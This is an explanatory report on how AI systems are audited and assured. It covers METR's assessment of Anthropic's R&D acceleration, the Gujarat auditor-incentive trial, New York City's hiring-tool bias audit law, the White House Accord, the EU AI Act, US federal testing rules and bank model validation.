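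According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models itself.

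METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about the method. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its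 models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. Faster staff also don't necessarily improve models at the same rate, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

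In a separate assessment of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Cotra went further and read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

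Part of the disagreement was about wording. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could have noticed that it obscured how close the company was to the threshold.

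### What Anthropic redacted, and what a reader can infer

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion on this.

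A reader can reasonably infer that Anthropic's progress has sped up, because outsiders who saw the company's data thought so and the published benchmark analysis supports the same conclusion. The size of the speed-up is much harder to judge from outside. The lowest published estimate, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration, and some of METR's reasons for settling on about 2 are redacted. The reader also has to trust Anthropic's data, because METR didn't run the unreleased models to confirm their scores.

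METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The assessment also can't support any claim about how much computing power Anthropic uses for safety.

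It doesn't fully match any of the assurance levels either. Eleven weeks on site, internal records and staff interviews resemble AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor would also test the models and examine how the company allocates its computing power. METR's list of what it could and couldn't discuss is probably more useful to a reader than an assurance level would be.

There are reasonable arguments for and against the redactions. Cotra argued in September that outside scientists may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders can tell careful evaluators from lenient ones, and rival companies can learn from each other's safety work. The November assessment falls short of that standard, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's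 reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. If faster AI development is dangerous, this is partly a safety argument, though it also suits Anthropic commercially.

Showing the full evidence to a few more people would ease the conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving regulators unredacted audit reports in some cases, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full METR report by subpoena. A second qualified reader could check METR's judgement without revealing anything to competitors.

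### An assurance process for ordinary systems

Most deployers run systems much closer to the letter sorter than to Anthropic's research models. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed a process for outsiders to assess such systems in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They call it "assurance" because they associate audits with punishment after the fact, whereas their process can begin before release and is meant to lead to improvements. It would count as an audit under Brundage and colleagues' broader definition.

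Kim and colleagues set five requirements for the process. It had to examine how people built a system as well as its results, and cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, including the people it affects. It also had to come with clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works in practice.

The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage. A set of interview questions, different for each role, helps the assessor find out whether people did those things. A "maturity matrix" describes good practice at each stage, and the assessor rates the system against it. The last part is a report template adapted from business accounting. At the housing office, the assessor might find from the responsibility matrix that nobody had the job of deciding which repairs count as urgent, a gap that rerunning the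 500 letters would not have uncovered.

The researchers tried the prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the process works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of the assessment in a system's life matters.

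This evidence is encouraging but limited. The team that designed the process also ran both trials, and the six experts gave their impressions of the process, which tests it less thoroughly than using it on their own systems would. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a one-off audit might find similar problems. They expect the main advantage of a standard process to be comparable results across systems, which two trials can't demonstrate. They also assume, but don't try to prove, that better development practices lead to better systems.

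### Whether a limited conclusion is worth having

No audit can certify that a system won't fail. Suppose the auditor draws 300 urgent letters at random and finds that the product filed every one correctly. If the true failure rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 letters without a failure, and no sample could show that it is zero. The calculation also assumes that future letters resemble the sampled ones and that nobody changes the product. Brundage and colleagues concede that even at AAL-4, auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

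People may still mistake an audit for a guarantee. The public thinks a financial audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. Auditors call this the expectations gap and have struggled with it for decades. A councillor who hears that the letter sorter "passed an audit" may well assume that it will never lose a report of a gas leak.

The housing office can make a good decision without a guarantee. If it expects 2,000 urgent letters a year, a failure rate below 1% means it should plan for up to about 20 mistakes. It can then decide whether to have staff check the queue each evening or to tell tenants to phone about gas problems. Without the audit, it would have to rely on the vendor's claims. The auditor's assumptions are also useful. If the conclusion applies only to version 4.2 and to letters in English, the office knows to ask again when the vendor releases version 4.3.

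An audit gives convincing assurance where the auditor can define a failure, count failures and name the assumptions that matter. The assurance is much weaker where most of the risk lies in one untested assumption being wrong. An auditor can honestly write "We assume that the company did not deceive us", but a reader who suspects deception gains almost nothing from the conclusion. Loss of control over AI is even harder to audit, because there is no settled way to measure the risk and so no agreed failure rate to bound.

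Even when an auditor can't show that a system is safe, it can still do useful work by finding faults in the argument for safety, which is easier. For example, METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer without having to prove anything about Opus 4.6. Boards and purchasers should therefore read an auditor's criticisms and assumptions before the verdict, and be wary of an audit report that contains neither.

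## Who pays auditors, and what audit requirements have produced

If the vendor of the letter sorter hires its own auditor, it can pick the one most likely to approve. Suppose four of the five available auditors would check the staff's labels before rerunning the test, and would report a score of 88%. The fifth charges half as much, accepts the labels without checking them and would confirm the advertised 92%. By choosing the fifth, the vendor can get the housing office a flattering report without anyone lying, and the four careful auditors will notice that they are losing work.

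In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report, while the people who rely on the report are not party to the contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no market that works otherwise. Under this arrangement, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor attract clients.

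In frontier AI, an evaluator's need for access can create the same conflict of interest as payment. An evaluator who needs a developer's permission to see internal records next year has a reason to be lenient this year, even if the developer pays them nothing.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have degrees in four relevant subjects and a new certificate every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running. But plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000,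 so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test new rules in an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random half of the plants came under the new rules for two years, starting in 2009.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
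| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it had agreed | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the engineers' |

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took unannounced readings at some plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% of the plants over the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

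The reforms made such false readings about 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not just from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while only 14% of the engineers' readings fell there.

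Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 50% over. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced it. Capping the highest readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

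The trial tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers had not randomised when they began. They tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee.

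### How far the trial applies to AI

Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because two competent engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings. An audit of the letter sorter can be checked in much the same way, since a second auditor can rerun the 500 letters, relabel a sample and compare the results. But METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before depended partly on judgement and had a wide margin of error. If a second evaluator estimated 1.5 times, that wouldn't show that METR had been careless or biased. It would be hard to pay auditors for accuracy in such work, because that requires a reliable answer to compare with theirs.

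Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. Forty-two firms worked in the first year of the trial, and each plant needed only three visits of about a day. By contrast, METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and few other organisations could have done that job. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where learning a client's business takes a long time.

Gujarat's worst polluters also faced a regulator that could disconnect their electricity, and they cleaned up. An AI developer whose only penalty is bad publicity might react less to an honest report. The trial is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report, but weaker evidence that changing those incentives would make AI companies behave better. Its findings apply best to routine audits of similar products, where someone can count the failures and a purchaser can refuse to buy.

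Companies still pay their own financial auditors, but the auditors are now supervised. Duflo and colleagues describe how the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a separate non-profit body, which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. The act also limited the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. Three former heads of the US financial regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed.

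The economists also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This is a concern for frontier AI because it has only a handful of large developers, and an evaluator with three clients could lose a third of its income by upsetting one.

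### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen people for jobs or promotion. Each year, employers must hire an independent auditor to test the software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

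The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool puts forward 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and continue to use the tool.

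The ratio can be very uncertain when there are few applicants. With 100 men and 100 women in the example, the 95% range is about 0.41 to 1.09, so the tool might not favour men at all. With 1,000 of each, the range is 0.57 to 0.78. Readers need to know the number of applicants to judge how uncertain the ratio is.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, researchers had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, and one gives its score the same weight as the interview while the other gives it slightly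 more, only the second needs an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, fell outside it or had no such tool. The researchers call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them. The fine for not publishing can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Employers also chose their auditors, and the published ratios alone aren't enough to tell whether that affected the results.

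By September 2024, around 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools. Whether that helped applicants depends on how fair the human reviewers were, and no law requires employers to publish an audit of those reviewers.

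### The State Comptroller's audit, and what followed

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report (2024-N-6) on the city's enforcement of the law in its first two years and judged the city's system ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations, which nobody had fully investigated, concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The review did not cover employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

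The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in two years, according to the software vendor's blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, only three of their 12 calls reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even a perfect hotline might have brought in few complaints, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software played a part in the decision, let alone whether the law covered it.

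*Null Compliance* had attributed the lack of proactive investigation to the law, which it said gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the department could investigate without one but rarely did. The department had also made little use of its own enforcement procedures or of the technical experts in another city office.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints, consult the technical experts and review bias audits more thoroughly. But it declined to find out why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff identified. As a result, an employer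 that publishes nothing and attracts no complaint can still expect to go unnoticed.

In January 2026, DLA Piper's lawyers predicted stricter enforcement. In late August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, still described enforcement as quiet but warned employers that this could change quickly if the department carried out the recommendations. Another city law, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, draw on the New York law but require notices to applicants and employees instead of bias audits.

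### Method, coverage and enforcement

Local Law 144 has failed in several unrelated ways, so its critics and defenders can easily end up arguing about different problems. Some of the failures come from the audit method. An impact ratio measures whether a tool selects groups at similar rates, but not whether it selects people who can do the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1. The required audit also leaves out age and disability. In 2023 the federal government settled its first case about bias in hiring software, over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit would not have tested for that. Auditors also usually lack direct access to the vendor's model and training data, so they may be unable to explain a low ratio.

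A better statistical method would not have fixed the low coverage, which was 18 reports from 391 employers. The law puts its duties on employers, who mostly rent the tools, and the city keeps no central register of audits. A regulator could improve coverage by requiring all employers that use screening software to register it and state how much weight they give its output, though this would add some paperwork for employers whose tools are harmless.

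Enforcement failed even where the method and the coverage were adequate. A reviewer can notice that an employer posted its results in the wrong place, or that an auditor was not independent, without a new theory of fairness. The Comptroller's staff found such problems at companies that the city had already reviewed.

In Gujarat, by contrast, about 70% of eligible plants submitted audits each year and the regulator punished violations when it had evidence, but the readings were often false. New York hardly tested a well-enforced requirement, so its experience is poor evidence against bias audits themselves. It is much better evidence that a legal duty to audit achieves little when the company decides whether the duty applies and nobody checks.

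### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the phrase "police yourselves" to sum up part of the message to the companies.

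The accord set no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting with the companies on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

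The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. An auditor who signs a contract in December may not know what criteria the company will have to meet. Each company also writes its own standards, so one that sets easy standards can pass an honest audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's report or specifies what the auditor must be allowed to see. Earlier audits of developers gave widely different levels of assurance, and all of them could have met a commitment this loose.

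Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then approve them. It could also agree to an assessment that leaves out the main risks, and customers might take its favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

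Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring it business and keep out competitors. Other commentators have similar interests. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor's commentary, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) advise boards to oversee AI more actively. They work for EY, one of the largest audit firms. These interests are a reason for caution when auditors recommend rules that favour established firms. But the gaps Desai describes are real, and evidence from Gujarat supports the worry about undercutting, since auditors there sold reports for less than the cost of the measurements.

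### Remedies and their costs

Governments and purchasers could make auditors more independent in several ways.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An outside body checks auditors' skills and independence before they can work | Leaves the client free to choose a lenient auditor; may shut out small firms |
| Random assignment | The client can no longer choose a lenient auditor | Needs many qualified auditors; each must learn an unfamiliar company |
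| Pooled payment | The auditor's fee no longer comes from the client | Someone must set the fee and make companies contribute |
| Oversight of auditors | Someone repeats or inspects a sample of audits | Needs skilled staff and wider access to confidential material |
| Liability | Auditors pay for losses that their carelessness causes | Encourages narrow conclusions; may drive auditors away |

Accreditation would help purchasers who can't judge an auditor's skill. But it did not stop Gujarat's auditors from writing what their clients wanted, even though the regulator could take away their certificates for false reports. Desai adds that if assurance becomes too expensive for small developers, part of the market will go without it.

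Random assignment and pooled payment work best together, and both require checks on the auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues explain that a client who can still choose the auditor will look for a lenient one, even if a central fund pays the fee. If the fee is too low, an assigned auditor will skimp on the work. If the fee is high but nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client.

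For ordinary products, purchasers could set up such a system themselves. For example, forty cities that buy letter sorters could charge vendors a fixed fee, assign auditors from a shared list and have a second auditor repeat one in five audits, chosen at random. If an auditor cut corners on ten audits, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of them was repeated. Vendors would probably raise their prices to recover the fee, which might be substantial, since the fixed fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the usual one. The cities would also have to agree on a common test.

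Frontier developers are harder to fit into this system. A developer may reasonably object to an assigned auditor who also works for a competitor, and few others are available. A regulator could instead approve the developer's choice and fix the contract for several years, so that the auditor would not lose next year's work over a critical report. But over those years, auditors may become too close to the people they examine. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

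Oversight of auditors has the best evidence behind it for its cost. In New York, a second review of 32 companies found at least 17 potential violations. A reviewer checking METR's work on Anthropic would also need the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Overseers can also collude with auditors. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might have begun to do so if the trial had gone on longer.

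Liability is the least certain of these remedies for AI. Without settled professional standards, a court will struggle to tell a careless audit from a careful one that missed something. Auditors could protect themselves by concluding very little, and a small non-profit evaluator might stop auditing. *Null Compliance* points out that an employer who publishes a poor impact ratio may be giving evidence to people who want to sue, and that no federal body has offered protection to employers who publish. Such protection would probably lead more employers to publish their audits, but it could also weaken the claims of applicants rejected by a biased tool.

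## How laws, purchasers and insurers use test results

Even after an auditor confirms the letter sorter's 92% score, the score's effect depends on how people use it, and so does the damage if it is wrong. A law may require the vendor to publish the score, or a city may refuse to buy any product that scores below a minimum. A vendor may promise the score in a contract, and an insurer may use it to set a premium.

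### What happens when the number is wrong

Suppose the product really files only 88% of letters correctly, and the vendor got 92% from an unusually easy sample.

Some laws, such as New York City's Local Law 144, require disclosure of test results but set no minimum score, so a result has no automatic consequences. An inflated score still misleads readers who act on it, and a later correction may not reach them.

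A threshold turns the score into a pass or a fail. If the city requires 90%, the four-point error gets this product accepted, but the same error would make no difference to a product that scores 98%. Luck also matters near the threshold. A product that files 88% of letters correctly has about a 9% chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 500. If five such products each sort a separate sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. The city could raise the threshold, but it would then reject more products that are good enough.

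A contract can make the vendor pay if a product is less accurate than promised. If a vendor promises a city that its product will file 92% of letters correctly, and it files only 88% correctly, the city can claim a repair or a refund, provided that it is allowed to test the product and the contract specifies how. The parties also need to agree on a margin, because a product with a long-run accuracy of exactly 92% would score below that on about half of all retests.

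Test errors affect insurance prices more gradually. An insurer that believes the product misfiles 8% of letters, when the true figure is 12%, expects a third fewer failures than will occur and charges too little. Vendors with poor products and inflated scores benefit most from these low prices, so they have the most reason to buy. If the insurer overestimates the failure rate instead, careful vendors may find the cover too expensive.

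### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring and AI in certain products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no minimum score, because an acceptable error rate depends on the purpose.

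Article 13 requires the provider (usually the company that developed the system) to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured and users can expect, and the known circumstances that could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of people. The instructions would give a purchaser much of what a usable test report should contain, although the article doesn't explicitly require a margin of error or the number of versions tested.

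A European city's letter-sorting software would probably fall outside these duties, because the act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Its recitals give the example of software that sorts incoming documents into categories. Software that assesses who qualifies for housing assistance would probably count as high-risk. Providers of most stand-alone systems check their own compliance, so a wrong accuracy figure could reach deployers without outside review.

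The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on July 27, six days before many were due to start. According to the National Law Review, the delay covers stand-alone uses including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

| Duties | Original start | Present position |
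|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the largest general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | In force |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards and guidelines they need. This is reasonable, because a provider can't easily show that its accuracy is "appropriate" before anyone has settled how to measure it. But buyers of stand-alone systems must wait another 16 months for a legal right to the accuracy figures. Until then, they can ask for the same information in their contracts.

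Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the duties for general-purpose models were not deferred. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and keep records of those attempts. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

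Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs its safety chapter defines in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable. It should also bring in independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Release therefore depends on test results, but the developer largely sets the threshold. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model, and it can't recall the model once people have downloaded the weights.

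The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

### Testing rules for US federal agencies

The US government's most detailed rules on testing AI apply to its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In M-25-21, OMB directs agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. In health care, for example, AI counts as high-impact by default if it affects diagnosis or treatment, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

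Before using such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions. It must also write an assessment of the expected benefits, risks and data quality, which an independent reviewer inside the agency checks. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for changes in how it works. Ho and colleagues point out that these duties rest on executive guidance, so a new administration can withdraw them without a vote in Congress.

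M-25-22 makes testing part of the contract by calling for quality-assurance surveillance plans, which define measurable results and require government staff to check them actively. Contracts must also allow continued monitoring and independent evaluation.

A city could write a similar plan for its letter sorter. Each month, staff would check 200 random letters, and the vendor would have to fix the product if it had filed fewer than 88% of them correctly. If the product still filed 92% of all letters correctly, it would fail this check by chance in about 2% of months. If its true rate had slipped to 85%, it would fail in about 86% of months.

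The licence that nearly barred a law school from any "test or review" of an AI product would have conflicted with these rules if a federal agency had been using the product for high-stakes work. Ho and colleagues suggest that the clause may have been standard wording in the vendor's form, or that the school had more bargaining power than it realised. Other purchasers may therefore be able to remove such clauses just by objecting. The Stanford researchers want Congress and OMB to declare them unenforceable in federal contracts for high-stakes AI. They also want OMB to clarify M-25-22, which protects an agency's right to disclose a vendor's test results "internally" but doesn't specify whether the agency may show them to an outside evaluator it has hired.

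### Whether agencies comply

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to adopt the required practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, including NASA, the Labor Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Others were still finishing or had reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. These are mostly the agencies' own accounts, so they are stronger evidence that agencies completed the paperwork than that they tested their systems well.

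Reclassification may be correct, but it is also the easiest way to comply. In August the government's personnel office said that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (Alder, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). In September the inspector general of the Small Business Administration called for better classification of the agency's high-impact uses (Bracken, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). Like New York's employers, federal agencies largely decide for themselves whether the rules cover their AI.

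The IRS has hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, 2026). Its inspector general also found that it inconsistently tracked data-quality checks for high-impact AI (Bracken, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, 2026). If those records are incomplete, managers can't tell an unchecked system from one that passed.

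A complete AI inventory may still contain little information about performance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found all the required information in the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 list of AI uses, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entries give little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools work. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department has failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards for transparency.

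Ho and colleagues found a clear example of poor measurement in the same department's paperwork for a system that selects travellers and cargo for inspection. The department reported beating its target on every measure, including uptime, the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers denied boarding. None showed how often the system was right or how many innocent people it flagged. An agency that chooses its own measures can satisfy a duty to report without learning whether its system works.

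A trial in Colorado produced better evidence. The state's labour department, working with Stanford researchers and the federal government, randomly assigned the use of a generative AI tool that helps staff establish the facts in benefit claims. Staff liked the tool, and results looked better than in the past. The team had expected the tool to save time, but it didn't when compared with the control group. It may have made decisions more consistent across reviewers. Without a control group, the department could easily have bought the tool for a benefit it didn't provide.

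Such trials need money and staff. Ho and colleagues report that the Treasury, with over 100,000 employees, has fewer than five people working full-time on evaluation. A central government unit that had run more than 120 evaluations since 2015 no longer exists.

### Model validation in banks

American banks have worked under detailed guidance on checking their models since 2011, when regulators issued SR 11-7. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Regulators expected banks to have each important model validated by people who had not built it and would not use it.

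The validators check whether the model's theory and data suit its purpose, and later compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 260 default instead of 200. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 14, so a gap of 60 is very unlikely to be chance. The validators would then ask whether the model is wrong or the economy has worsened. They can compare predictions with results because lenders eventually learn whether each borrower defaulted, but there is often no such outcome against which to check a chatbot's advice to a customer.

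Banks also keep an inventory of their models, with information such as each model's purpose, owner and validation results. A bank can use the inventory to find every model that uses a faulty data source or is overdue for a check.

The three federal banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published its notice as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and products from outside vendors, but the regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still object when poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law, as KPMG's *Model Risk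 Management* explains.

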